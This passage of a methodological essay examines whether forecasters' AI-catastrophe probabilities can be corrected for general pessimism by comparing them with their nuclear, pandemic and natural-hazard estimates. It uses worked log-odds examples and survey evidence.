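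Agreement is weaker evidence when people share sources. If most people believe that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, those who correctly say Harrisburg look incompetent. This problem is worse for forecasts of catastrophe than for trivia, because forecasters read one another's work and nobody can look up the answer.

The consensus and intercept models also treat Ben differently. He agrees with Cal on all the controls, so he would seem a competent respondent with a normal shift, but the consensus model treats his 20% for AI as an error around a shared truth. The intercept model keeps that deviation as his view. It therefore suits a reader who wants to know what Ben thinks after removing his general level, while a consensus model suits one who wants a single figure for the whole group.

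The 2023 model also allows several consensus answers, or "cultural truths", and assigns each person to one. That could suit the XPT, where experts and superforecasters differed by about the same factor on AI and nuclear war. But if the software puts Ana in a culture of worried forecasters, it measures her shift relative to that culture. Much of the 2.4 gap between her and Cal then counts as a difference between cultures, which no correction removes.

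### What the answers cannot identify

No amount of data of this kind can fix the absolute level. Adding any constant c to every intercept, and subtracting λⱼc from every hazard mean, leaves all the predictions unchanged:

**μⱼ + λⱼθᵢ = (μⱼ − λⱼc) + λⱼ(θᵢ + c)**

Like plain subtraction, the model therefore can't show whether a group is realistic or too gloomy, so researchers require the intercepts to average zero by convention. The 18 judges averaged zero for the same reason, and *Analysis of rater severity on written expression exam* accordingly defines a severe rater as one whose marks are lower than expected given what other raters gave the same people.

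Known outcomes can remove this ambiguity. *Probability aggregation in time-series* (2014) describes a hierarchical model of experts' forecasts on 166 geopolitical events. The researchers first estimated the unknowns under an arbitrary constraint, then used a calibration step to convert them to an unconstrained scale. This approach is reasonable to try for events that either happened or did not happen by May 2013, but there is no comparable set of AI catastrophes.

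The answers also don't show whether an intercept comes from temperament, a habit with numbers or a fragility view. Even in forecasting tournaments, where outcomes are known, researchers dispute what each person's estimates reflect. Mellers and colleagues concluded in 2014 that teamwork and training in probability improved people's forecasting ability. *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting* reanalysed the data with an item response model, which estimates a hidden ability for each person, and reached a different interpretation. Its subtitle attributes the problem to "uncontrolled method variance", meaning differences caused by how the researchers collected the forecasts.

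Researchers can bring in outside evidence by adding a predictor for the intercept. Suppose every participant fills in a questionnaire on trait anxiety, and each standard deviation of anxiety goes with an intercept 0.4 higher. The researchers could then subtract only the part of the intercept that anxiety predicts. If Ana scored two standard deviations above average, her AI estimate would fall from 20% to 10%. If she had an average score, it would stay at 20%, however high her answers about nuclear war and pandemics were. This method requires a good questionnaire and a large sample, and it would miss any gloominess that the questionnaire doesn't measure.

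## When AI is one of the reasons for high nuclear and biological estimates

Some people give high estimates for war and pandemics partly because they expect AI to make both more likely. A reader who uses those estimates as controls attributes them to general pessimism and lowers the person's AI estimate, so the belief that AI increases other risks ends up reducing the estimate of AI risk.

### Ana's estimate without the AI part

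Ana put the chance of a catastrophic engineered pandemic at 10%. Suppose she would say 2%, and keep her other answers the same, if she thought nobody would build advanced AI this century. In log-odds, her pandemic answer falls from −2.20 to −3.89, which lowers her control mean from −3.00 to −3.56. Because Ana is one of the group's three members, the group's control mean falls too, from −4.58 to −4.76. Her AI answer is now 2.17 above her own control mean instead of 1.61. Adding the group's mean of −4.76 gives −2.59, or 7.0%, compared with 4.9% under the uncorrected method. With the partial pooling from the earlier example, her figure rises from 7.1% to 9.2%, so pooling doesn't remove the problem.

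This calculation assumes that Ben's and Cal's control answers include no risk that comes from AI. That is easy to believe for Cal, who gives AI only 2%, but less so for Ben, who gives it 20%. If Ben's 1% for engineered pandemics would be 0.2% without advanced AI, Ana's adjusted figure is 5.9% instead of 7.0%, and Ben's is 40% instead of 31%. If AI multiplied all three people's pandemic odds by the same factor, its effect would be part of the group's level, and Ana's adjusted figure would return to 4.9%.

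The size of the error therefore depends on how much people disagree about what AI adds to other dangers. They probably disagree most about this when they also disagree about AI itself, which is when a reader is most likely to want to adjust for disposition.

### Evidence from biological forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. The median expert estimated a 0.3% chance that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median rose to 1.5% when the experts were asked to suppose that AI could match a top team of virologists on a test about troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The generalists' results were similar.

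That is a rise of 1.6 in log-odds, close to the 1.7 that AI adds to Ana's pandemic answer in the example. The experts were estimating a much smaller disaster over a single year, so the match is partly luck, but it makes Ana's 2% look like a reasonable guess.

Safeguards affected the experts' estimates almost as much. When the experts supposed that AI had enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus, their median estimate was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% when they also supposed that AI companies protected their models against misuse and that the law required sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. A person's pandemic estimate may therefore depend on both how capable they expect AI systems to be and how responsibly they expect AI companies to behave.

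The 0.3% estimate came mostly from people who thought AI wouldn't match the virologists until after 2030. Anyone who expected it sooner had a good reason to give a higher estimate, so if two forecasters disagreed only about the speed of AI progress, one would have seemed more pessimistic about epidemics. By April 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute and its partner SecureBio had found that OpenAI's o3 model already matched the virologists.

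In a later survey, people changed their biological estimates after learning something about AI. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, surveyed 77 forecasters before and after a randomized trial in which 153 novices tried laboratory tasks, some with access to AI models from mid-2025 and some with only the internet. The median forecaster expected 27% of the AI group to complete the three main tasks. The actual figure was 5.2%, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

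Of the 65 forecasters who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, or about 0.4 in log-odds. The forecasters' temperaments presumably hadn't changed in three months, but they had seen one another's forecasts, so the trial may not explain the whole fall. When Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a future trial in which AI made novices five times as successful, the median was 0.7%. This increase was smaller than in the first survey, which suggests that how much AI adds to an estimate depends a lot on which AI development people have in mind.

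The XPT data may show the same link. In the post-tournament survey, seven experts on biological risk gave a combined median of 1.01% for human extinction from pathogens by 2100, while the superforecasters gave 0.012%. Yet the two groups gave fairly similar answers to narrower questions about laboratory escapes and biological weapons. Bridget Williams, who wrote up these results with the Forecasting Research Institute, suggested that one or both groups may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates for particular routes. Or the experts may have been thinking of routes that the narrower questions left out, such as an AI releasing a pathogen on purpose. In that case, much of the experts' apparent pessimism about pathogens would be a belief about AI, but seven people are too few to tell.

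### Nuclear war, and extinction through other hazards

There is less evidence on nuclear war, and it consists mostly of qualitative judgements. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*, the XPT teams argued mainly about how to count past uses of nuclear weapons, how dangerous the Cold War's near misses were, and how bad a nuclear winter would be. They also raised several other uncertainties, one of which was the effect of transformative AI (AI that changes the economy profoundly). In a later panel run by the Open Nuclear Network (2024), the median estimate of the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045 was 5% among experts and 1% among superforecasters. The reasons for higher estimates included "technological vulnerabilities", which could include AI, as well as geopolitical tension and the spread of nuclear weapons.

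More recent assessments discuss AI directly. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) draws on workshops with more than 300 people about AI and biological, cyber, nuclear and military risks. It concludes that AI may give malicious actors more capability, make complicated systems more likely to fail, and leave less time to respond, but it does not estimate how much these effects raise the chance of nuclear war. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* lists questions about whether the United States or China will put a neural network into its nuclear command systems before 2028, alongside questions about nuclear policy and testing. Asking the same people both sets of questions would show how closely they connect the two subjects.

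On this evidence, people's views of AI probably affect their nuclear estimates less than their estimates for engineered pandemics. Some people who expect AI to become far more capable than humans may be exceptions, since they may think it will completely change deterrence.

A 2025 report from RAND, an American research organization, shows the link in the other direction, with other hazards contributing to AI risk. Michael Vermeer and his colleagues asked whether AI could cause human extinction, including through other hazards, and found it possible but extremely difficult. According to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*, they judged nuclear war and climate change to be unlikely routes and pandemics a bigger threat. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, the RAND author calls pandemics and nuclear war more tangible concerns than "AI doom".

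Someone who reasons this way might give AI extinction a low probability partly because they think a nuclear war would leave survivors. Their low nuclear estimate is one of the reasons for their low AI estimate, but the correction would treat the nuclear estimate as a sign of cheerfulness and raise the AI estimate, which is Ana's problem in reverse.

### Counting a catastrophe that AI helped to cause

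When AI helps to cause a war or a pandemic, a forecaster has to decide which question it belongs under. The XPT's nuclear question covered deaths that would have been extremely unlikely "but for" the involvement of nuclear weapons in the previous year. This test doesn't depend on who launched the weapons, so deaths in a nuclear war started by an AI system would count. But Hadshar reports that teams discussing the AI questions listed nuclear weapons and pathogens among the ways AI could cause a catastrophe. A forecaster could therefore reasonably include the same war in both answers.

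The narrower biological questions had the opposite problem. They separated weapons used by states from weapons used by non-state actors, defined as individuals, groups or organizations without official ties to a government. Williams noted that a pathogen released by an AI might fit neither category. The organizers counted possible laboratory leaks as fractions, so if a panel of experts thought there was a 30% chance that an outbreak had come from a laboratory, it would count as 0.3 of a leak. Researchers could treat AI's role in a pandemic the same way, although experts might find it harder to judge how much an AI system had contributed than where a virus came from.

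Other organizations separate AI risks from biological risks differently. The answer to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's question *Will human bioengineering activities cause a biological event of high consequence* depends on whether reputable sources find it highly likely that bioengineering caused the event, apparently regardless of whether AI helped. An MIT expert study, by contrast, includes weapons development among its 24 AI risks. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reports that the experts gave 18 of those risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. These figures aren't comparable with Ana's, because the threshold for a catastrophe included $100 billion in financial losses. But a reader who took the AI estimate from a study like this and the control from the XPT would count the same biological attack in both.

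Suppose Ana believes there is an 8% chance of a catastrophic pandemic that AI helped to cause, a 2% chance of any other engineered pandemic, and a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe that doesn't involve a pathogen. Suppose also, for simplicity, that at most one of these will happen. The first row of the table gives her original answers.

| Where Ana counts the AI-caused pandemic | Stated AI figure | Stated pandemic figure | Adjusted AI figure |
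|---|---|---|---|
| Under both | 20% | 10% | 4.9% |
| Under AI only | 20% | 2% | 7.0% |
| Under pandemics only | 12% | 10% | 2.7% |
| Under neither | 12% | 2% | 3.9% |

Ana's beliefs are the same in every row, but her adjusted figure ranges from 2.7% to 7.0%. Counting the AI-caused pandemic only under pandemics lowers her adjusted figure in two ways, because it takes eight points off her AI answer and makes her look more pessimistic. The last two rows are also narrower in scope, since they leave out AI catastrophes that involve a pathogen. Forecasters who agreed about everything would still have different adjusted figures if they interpreted the questions differently.

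Researchers could look for double counting by asking each person for the total chance of a catastrophe from any cause. Ana's AI and pandemic answers add up to 30%, but the chance of at least one happening is 22%. The XPT included a question about the total. The superforecasters' median was 9.05% for a catastrophe by 2100, while their medians for biological, AI, nuclear and natural catastrophes add up to about 8%. There is no sign of heavy double counting in these figures, but medians from different questions needn't add up, and the total may include dangers that had no separate question. Comparing each participant's total with their separate answers would be a better test.

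Subtracting one hazard from a total has a similar weakness. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) calculates from the XPT that superforecasters give a 0.9% chance of extinction by 2100 from everything except engineered pandemics. Their figure for engineered pandemics is tiny, so its overlap with AI risk hardly matters. For someone with Ana's beliefs, subtracting engineered pandemics would also subtract much of the risk from AI.

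### Asking about a world without advanced AI

A researcher could avoid much of this by asking people to estimate each control hazard assuming that nobody develops advanced AI. Ana would then say 2% for engineered pandemics, and her answer would no longer include her views on AI. Forecasters are used to conditional questions. After the XPT, the organizers asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 was 1% under that assumption, whereas the same people's median for extinction from AI had been 0.225%. The experts' median rose from 2% to 6%.

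People asked to estimate nuclear and biological risks in a world without advanced AI may wonder why it never arrived. Suppose Ana thinks there is a 90% chance of advanced AI by 2100, and that in half of the remaining 10%, a nuclear war or a pandemic has stopped the research. If she takes the question literally, she should put the chance of one of those catastrophes at 50% at least, far above her ordinary estimates. The question therefore has to include a reason. It is probably better to ask people to suppose that advanced AI turns out to be technically impossible than that a treaty bans it, because governments that can agree on a ban may also be less likely to fight a nuclear war.

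"Advanced" also needs a definition, because by 2025 AI had already reached a level on the virology test that most of the experts had expected only after 2030. The condition could instead name particular developments. Between May 2022 and October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute worked on choosing questions about such developments, interviewing 24 people to build "conditional trees", a method for generating questions about long-term risks such as those from AI.

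Even with a well-worded condition, people have to imagine a lot. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, a 2026 paper, contrasts biological risk with cyberattacks, for which experts have decades of records. Sophisticated modern biological attacks have a base rate of effectively zero, so experts already have to reason about events that never happened. Asking them how common such attacks would be without AI adds another hypothetical, which is likely to make their answers noisier.

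Asking for several related numbers would at least expose inconsistent answers. If Ana gives 10% for engineered pandemics overall, 2% without advanced AI and an 80% chance that advanced AI arrives, her estimate for a world with advanced AI should be 12%, since 0.8 × 12% + 0.2 × 2% = 10%. If she gives 40% for that case, at least one of her answers is wrong.

The XPT's own figures are hard to reconcile in this way. The superforecasters' median for extinction from any cause by 2100 was 1%, and their median assuming AGI by 2070 was also 1%, as if AGI made no difference. Different numbers of people answered the two questions, and the organizers worded them differently, so this may not reflect what any individual thought. Metaculus' *By five years after AGI, will an engineered pandemic have infected one billion people?* (2024) had a community forecast of 5% from 54 forecasters. That number doesn't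 show how much AI contributes without a forecast for the same period in a world without AGI.

Forecasters can also manipulate these questions. If Ana knows how the correction works, she can reduce its effect on her AI estimate by attributing more of her other worries to AI. Hiding the purpose of the questions would help, but that would be difficult with people who follow debates about AI risk.

### Other ways to remove AI from the controls

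A researcher could instead ask what share of each estimate is due to AI. Ana would say 80% of her 10% pandemic estimate, which again leaves 2%. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a more careful method, in which experts estimate how each part of a risk scenario changes with AI capability, giving a best guess and a range, and discuss the evidence before settling on a figure. If Ana gave a range of 50% to 95% for AI's share of her pandemic estimate, the remainder would be between 5% and 0.5%, and her adjusted AI figure would be between 5.7% and 9.3%.

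When a catastrophe has several necessary causes, it is hard to say how much of it to attribute to AI. A war might require both a faulty AI warning and a crisis between two governments. Two forecasters who agree about what would happen could still attribute different shares of that war to AI, one saying all of it and the other half. The share can also be negative. Some XPT teams thought that AI might make nuclear first strikes less feasible and make it easier to develop defences against pathogens. Someone who expects AI to prevent more pandemics than it causes would give a higher pandemic estimate without it, so removing AI's share would make them look more pessimistic.

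Using only natural hazards avoids nearly all of these questions, but answers about natural hazards respond weakly to disposition. Adjusting Ana's AI estimate with only her natural-disaster answer gives 5.1%, almost the same as the original 4.9%. She gave natural disasters ten times the probability that Ben and Cal did, and a belief about AI is unlikely to be the reason. This is some evidence that AI doesn't explain all of her high answers, though one answer about such a rare event is a weak basis for a correction.

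The last option is to use answers a person gave before they became interested in AI. Disposition is supposed to be stable, so an estimate of nuclear risk from 2010 should still reflect it. Older estimates also show that people could be very worried about pathogens before the recent progress in AI. In Williams's comparison, Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 figure for extinction from biological causes by 2100 was 2.05%, about twice that of the XPT's experts.

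But few people have recorded such estimates, and the dangers have changed since. Some XPT forecasters thought the war in Ukraine had made nuclear use unusually likely, so a person who was relaxed in 2010 might have good reasons to give a higher figure today. The researcher would also need a comparison group that answered the same questions at the same time, because comparing Ana's 2010 answers with Ben's from 2022 would confuse differences in disposition with the effects of twelve years of news. It can also be hard to tell when a person started to worry about AI, since they may have thought about it for years before saying so in public.

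## Shared causes and sincere views about a fragile civilization

Expecting trouble from AI is one of several beliefs that can raise a person's estimates for more than one catastrophe. Someone who expects a war between great powers has reason to give higher estimates for nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI. Someone who thinks civilization is fragile, as Ana may, has reason to give higher estimates for almost every catastrophe. The correction attributes both people's higher estimates to a gloomy disposition.

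### Causes that several catastrophes share

In *The Precipice*, Ord calls something an "existential risk factor" if it raises the total risk of existential catastrophe, even if it isn't one itself. His main example is war between great powers. Even a very large war would probably leave survivors, but the threat of one gives governments reasons to develop new weapons, rush technologies they would otherwise treat carefully, and stop cooperating on other problems. Ord measures a factor by how much the total risk would fall if the factor were as low as it could be. By that measure, he thinks great-power war matters more than many hazards that people study separately, such as asteroids.

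Weak institutions and cheaper destructive technology also fit this definition. If the equipment for making a virus costs a tenth as much, more people can start a pandemic. A similar fall in the price of computing lets more people train a dangerous AI system.

As with AI's effect on pandemics, a common cause distorts the correction only if people disagree about it. Suppose Fay puts the chance of a great-power war this century at 10% and Gil puts it at 50%, but they agree about what would follow with or without a war.

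| | If a great-power war happens | If it doesn't | Fay's estimate | Gil's estimate | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 20% | 1% | 2.9% | 10.5% | 1.37 |
| Engineered pandemic | 6% | 1% | 1.5% | 3.5% | 0.87 |
| AI | 15% | 5% | 6% | 10% | 0.55 |

With Fay as the baseline and the first two hazards as controls, a reader would subtract 1.12 from the log-odds of Gil's AI estimate and get 3.5%. Gil would then seem less worried about AI than Fay, although their only disagreement gives him more reason to worry. The subtraction is too large because the control hazards depend more on war than AI catastrophe does. With asteroids as the control, Gil's estimate would stay at 10%, since war doesn't affect the number of asteroids.

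A researcher could ask everyone for the chance of a great-power war and compare only people who give similar answers. That would remove the effect of war expectations from the controls. But Gil may expect a war because he is gloomy, and then his disposition would have affected his AI estimate indirectly, through his expectation of war.

Ord's figures show that a person who takes common causes seriously needn't give high estimates for every hazard. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from all natural hazards over the next century at about one in 10,000. That is only 0.9 in log-odds above the median superforecaster's figure for natural extinction in the XPT, whereas his estimate for engineered pandemics was 5.8 above the median superforecaster's.

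### Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) gives a general reason to expect trouble from new technology. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom asks what would have happened if physicists had discovered that anybody could make an atomic bomb at home from common materials. Governments could have banned the materials, but a few people in every large city would still have wanted to kill as many others as possible.

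Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, governments can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing great harm, countries can't reliably solve global problems together, and people's motives vary enough that some will act destructively. Bostrom left open whether this is true, but he thought it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

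Someone who accepts the hypothesis can give high figures for engineered pandemics and AI without knowing much about viruses or computers, because the argument starts from general premises about invention and government. But it gives no reason to raise an estimate for volcanoes, since nobody invents them, so it can't explain why Ana gives natural disasters ten times the probability that Cal does. The view that civilization is fragile can explain all her answers, since it also concerns how governments would respond to an eruption.

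### How much belief the correction removes

Let F be the amount by which a fragility view raises a person's answers above the group's, in addition to their disposition, D. The amount by which the person's control average exceeds the group's is then

**control average − group's average = D + F + noise**

Suppose that D and F are uncorrelated and that each raises every answer equally, including the one about AI. Suppose also that there are enough controls to make the noise negligible. Subtracting the control average removes D and F together, and the expected share of the subtracted amount that was belief is

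**Var(F) / [Var(D) + Var(F)]**

A person's high average is more likely to come from whichever component varies more between people. If temperaments hardly differed but opinions of governments differed widely, someone who gave high estimates would most likely have a low opinion of governments.

Ana's control answers are on average 1.58 above the group's. If half of the variance comes from fragility views, then on average only 0.79 of that gap is due to disposition. Subtracting 0.79 from her AI answer of −1.39 gives −2.18, or 10.2%. Subtracting the full 1.58 gives 4.9%.

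| Share of the variance from fragility views | Amount to subtract from Ana's AI answer | Ana's adjusted figure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.58 | 4.9% |
| A quarter | 1.18 | 7.1% |
| Half | 0.79 | 10.2% |
| Three-quarters | 0.39 | 14.4% |
| All | 0 | 20% |

The 10.2% is an average over everyone who would give Ana's control answers, and her own figure could be far from it. Suppose D and F each have a variance of 1, adding up to the variance of 2 that the earlier example assumed for forecaster intercepts. Disposition then accounts for 0.79 of her 1.58 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.71, and a rough 95% range for her adjusted figure is 3% to 31%. The top of the range is above her stated 20% because she might be a cheerful person with a very low opinion of governments. More questions about war and pandemics wouldn't narrow the range, since each one also measures the sum of D and F.

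Partial pooling doesn't solve this problem either. It shrinks Ana's 1.58 to 1.18 to allow for noise, but half of the 1.18 would still reflect belief rather than disposition. Removing only the disposition half would give an estimate of 12.1%.

To estimate the ratio of Var(F) to Var(D) among real forecasters, a researcher would need to know something about why they gave their answers.

### What sceptics and worried forecasters disagreed about in 2023

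The fullest record of such reasons comes from the eight-week project that Karger described, with 22 participants who disagreed about AI risk. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024) report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that, at the end of the project, the median worried participant gave a 20% probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.12%. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. By the end, each side could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main reason for the gap.

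Some of the disagreement was about the world in general. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, so any rapid extinction seemed unlikely to them. The worried participants started from the observation that the arrival of humans had led to the extinction of large mammals on most continents, so they expected things to go badly when something cleverer than humans arrived. They also trusted theoretical arguments with several steps more than the sceptics did, who thought such arguments were a poor guide to the future.

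The two groups also disagreed about how society would respond to danger. Sceptics thought that governments and companies would notice harmful AI systems and restrain them, and one compared humanity to an immune system. The worried participants replied that regulation usually comes after an incident, and that companies have strong incentives to hurry. The forecasts show a similar difference. The median sceptic gave a 20.4% chance that somebody would develop powerful AI by 2100 but that it would not be widely used, because of coordinated decisions, cost or some other reason. The median worried participant gave 4%.

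Either view could change a person's estimate for any hazard. One worried participant, whom the report calls Riley, argued that society would respond badly to AI because it had responded badly to other dangers. Riley cited the Cuban missile crisis, the years when American launch codes were reportedly all zeros, the failure to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, and the weak response to climate change. Somebody who reasons like this will presumably also give a high estimate for nuclear war, based on the same evidence. Using that estimate as a control would then remove part of the reasoning behind the AI estimate.

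A belief about survival could likewise affect every extinction estimate. Several sceptics thought it nearly impossible to kill everyone, pointing to Iqaluit in northern Canada, reachable only by air or sea, and to the millions of subsistence farmers in Papua New Guinea. Such a belief would lower a person's extinction estimates for nuclear war and pathogens as well as for AI, whatever their disposition. It should matter less for disasters that leave many survivors. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the two groups' medians were 1% and 32%, a gap of 3.8 in log-odds compared with 5.3 for existential catastrophe. Beliefs about survival may therefore explain some of the disagreement, but not most of it.

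The project provides limited evidence about control hazards because nearly all its questions were about AI, so we can't tell whether the worried group would also have given higher figures for nuclear war. Rosenberg and colleagues didn't know why people reasoned so differently, and they listed personality as one possible cause, along with knowledge of AI, professional training and social incentives. In one recorded call, the moderator thought the dispute came back to a general question, "by default, do we expect everything to be fine". A person's answer to that could come from reading history or from temperament.

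### Whether temperament produces the belief

People who favour adjusting can accept everything above and reply that the view that civilization is fragile may itself come from temperament. History contains many near misses and successes, such as the eradication of smallpox, and an anxious reader may remember the near misses better. The commenter who proposed personality tests for the XPT went further and suggested that high neuroticism is close to a strong prior belief that the world is dangerous. If that is right, Ana's reading only gave her reasons for a conclusion she would have reached anyway.

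The algebra can allow for this. Suppose that D and F still have equal variances but now have a correlation of ρ, and that temperament is the reason for it. F then consists of ρD plus a part that doesn't depend on temperament, so the sum D + F contains (1 + ρ)D. The share of the subtracted amount that comes from temperament, directly or through the belief, is

**(1 + ρ) / 2**

If the correlation ρ is zero, the share is half, as before. If ρ is 0.5, the share is three-quarters and Ana's adjusted figure is 7.1%. The commenter is in effect claiming that ρ is close to 1, which is the only case where full subtraction would be right.

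Some findings link neuroticism to how people see the world. *Emerging adults' neuroticism links with depressive symptoms* cites a meta-analysis in which more neurotic people believed less strongly that life treats them justly, and suggests that anxiety may keep people from seeing their environment as stable and orderly. *How Primal World Beliefs Influence Personality* (2024), a post on the blog Progress Focused that summarizes work by the psychologists Jeremy Clifton and Alia Crum, reports that people who see the world as safe tend to score lower on neuroticism. Neither source suggests that the link is nearly perfect.

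People's general beliefs about the world seem to depend little on what has happened to them, which is a more awkward finding for defenders of the fragility view. *Testing If Primal World Beliefs Reflect Experiences* (Clifton, 2020) collects the evidence. Among 735 undergraduates, those who had been through more trauma saw the world as only slightly less benevolent, with a correlation of −0.14. Clifton calculated that even surviving the Holocaust had a correlation of only 0.31 with seeing the world as less benevolent. In a sample of 524 Americans, women did not see the world as more dangerous than men did, and people who had grown up poor did not see it as significantly less abundant. Clifton warns that these last results came from a preliminary questionnaire and from thousands of comparisons.

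He suspects that such beliefs mostly shape how people interpret events. Someone who thinks the world is dangerous sees a car accident as confirmation, while someone who thinks it is safe sees bad luck. A belief that stays the same whatever happens raises a person's estimates regardless of the evidence, as disposition does, even if the person experiences it as an opinion rather than a feeling.

But Clifton also describes a mistake that the adjusters could be making. Psychologists can watch an animal in several environments, but they can watch people in only one, the world. If people don't notice that they disagree about what kind of world it is, they will attribute behaviour that comes from the disagreement to one another's temperament. Someone who thinks civilization is robust may take Ana's answers only as a sign that she is anxious.

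Beliefs may also affect feelings. *World Beliefs Moderate the Effects of Trauma and Severe Illness* found that people who saw the world as safe, fair, improvable and inclined to heal were less likely to be anxious or depressed after very bad experiences. The study did not change anyone's beliefs, so it doesn't prove that beliefs caused the difference, but it makes sense that a person who sincerely expects civilization to fail would be anxious about it. If so, removing everything associated with anxiety would also remove some of the belief that caused it.

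A fragility view is also narrower than a belief about the whole world, and it may respond to evidence more readily. Six of the 11 worried participants in the 2023 project lowered their AI forecasts, and three of the six said that governments or the public were taking the risk more seriously than they had expected. One of the three went from 60% to 30%, partly for this reason. A lasting temperament would hardly have changed in two months. These changes are imperfect evidence of a fragility view, because worried participants had often told the researchers that particular new policies wouldn't change their forecasts much. Someone with a fragility view should also lower their estimates for other hazards a little after seeing governments react sensibly to AI, but nobody asked whether the participants had done so.

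If anxiety leads some people to distrust governments, calmness presumably leads others to trust them. Anyone who attributes the belief that civilization is fragile to disposition should therefore do the same with the sceptics' confidence, and raise the sceptics' AI estimates accordingly.

### Measuring anxiety and beliefs separately

Researchers could learn more by measuring temperament and belief with different instruments. Temperament is usually measured with the 20-item trait scale of the State–Trait Anxiety Inventory. Neuroticism scales can be very short. One in *Sensory-processing sensitivity versus the sensory-processing theory* has items on whether people are tense or worried by nature, prone to fears and prone to depression. These items are about the person, so somebody can score low and still think governments mishandle every danger.

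*Primal World Beliefs* (Clifton, Baker and colleagues, 2018) introduced the Primals Inventory, a questionnaire covering 26 beliefs about the basic character of the world. They consist of an overall belief that the world is good, three broad beliefs that it is safe, enticing and alive, and 22 narrower ones. The most relevant to catastrophes are whether the world is safe or dangerous and whether it tends to heal and stabilize or to decay and fall apart. These beliefs are about as stable in adults as personality traits, according to *Predictors of young adults primal world beliefs in eight countries* (2025), so consistently high answers over the years would not show whether a forecaster's temperament or beliefs produced them. *Brief Measures of the Four Highest-Order Primal World Beliefs* (Clifton and Yaden) offers a shorter version that measures the belief about safety but not the one about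 falling apart.

Even the full inventory doesn't quite measure whether someone thinks civilization is fragile. A person can feel safe in daily life, trust strangers and still expect governments to ignore a warning about a virus. A researcher would need to add questions, such as how often governments act on expert warnings before a disaster.

Other answers could help to separate the explanations, as in this list of what each would predict for someone like Ana.

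| | Anxious temperament | Fragility view | Reluctance to give small numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trait anxiety | high | near average | near average |
| Estimates for everyday misfortunes | high | near average | high if the event is rare |
| Estimates for harmless rare events | near average | near average | high |
| Written reasons | differ between hazards | cite the same failures of government | few |
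| Effect of a sad news story | estimates rise | little change | little change |

Harmless rare events, such as the next car to pass a window being yellow, involve neither fear nor governments, so high estimates for them suggest a habit of giving high numbers. Suppose Ana is 0.2 above the group on these questions, 0.5 above it on rare everyday misfortunes and 1.58 above it on the three control hazards. The habit accounts for 0.2 and anxiety for another 0.3, leaving about 1.1 for her views on large dangers. Subtracting only the 0.5 for habit and anxiety lowers her AI estimate from 20% to 13%. This assumes that anxiety affects a question about broken bones as much as one about nuclear war, which nobody has shown.

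Written reasons are easy to collect, since forecasters in projects like the XPT write them anyway. Readers who can't see the numbers could record whether a person mentions the same failures of government under nuclear war, pandemics and AI, as Riley did for AI. But people are good at finding reasons for a figure they have already chosen. Asking for a second set of estimates, on the assumption that governments had handled the Covid-19 pandemic quickly and well, would reveal more. Someone who thinks civilization is fragile should then give lower figures for several hazards, while someone whose figures come from anxiety has less reason to change them.

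Mood experiments like Johnson and Tversky's could provide the missing number, the loading of the AI question on disposition alone. If giving a sad story to a random half of the forecasters raised their control answers by 0.4 in log-odds and their AI answers by 0.2, the AI loading would be about 0.5. Shared reasons would not affect this estimate, because the story contains no information about the hazards. But the estimate would apply to Ana only if a lasting temperament works like a passing mood, which Stöber's results make doubtful.

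### What an imperfect questionnaire leaves behind

Researchers with an anxiety score for each forecaster would probably control for it and check whether people's nuclear estimates still predicted their AI estimates. Even if they did, it would often be wrong to attribute the remaining link to shared reasons, as Westfall and Yarkoni (2016) explain in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*.

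They simulated 120 summer days on which ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools both rose with the temperature. The two had a correlation of 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced it to about zero, as it should. When they controlled instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.40, the correlation fell only to 0.33, because controlling for a noisy measure of heat removes only part of the effect of heat. They repeated the simulation 10,000 times, and in 92% of the runs ice cream sales still seemed to predict drownings after they controlled for the ratings.

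The same arithmetic applies to forecasters. Suppose that nuclear and AI estimates have a correlation of 0.5, and that disposition is the only reason. The correlation that remains after controlling for an anxiety score with reliability α is

**(0.5 − 0.5α) / (1 − 0.5α)**

If the questionnaire measured temperament perfectly, adjusting for it would leave no correlation between the two estimates. With a reliability of 0.8, which psychologists usually consider good, the remaining correlation is 0.17, just enough to be statistically significant among the XPT's 169 participants. With a reliability of 0.4, it is 0.38. Researchers using a good questionnaire and a proper test could therefore report that forecasters share reasons for worrying about nuclear war and AI, when in this example they share only a temperament.

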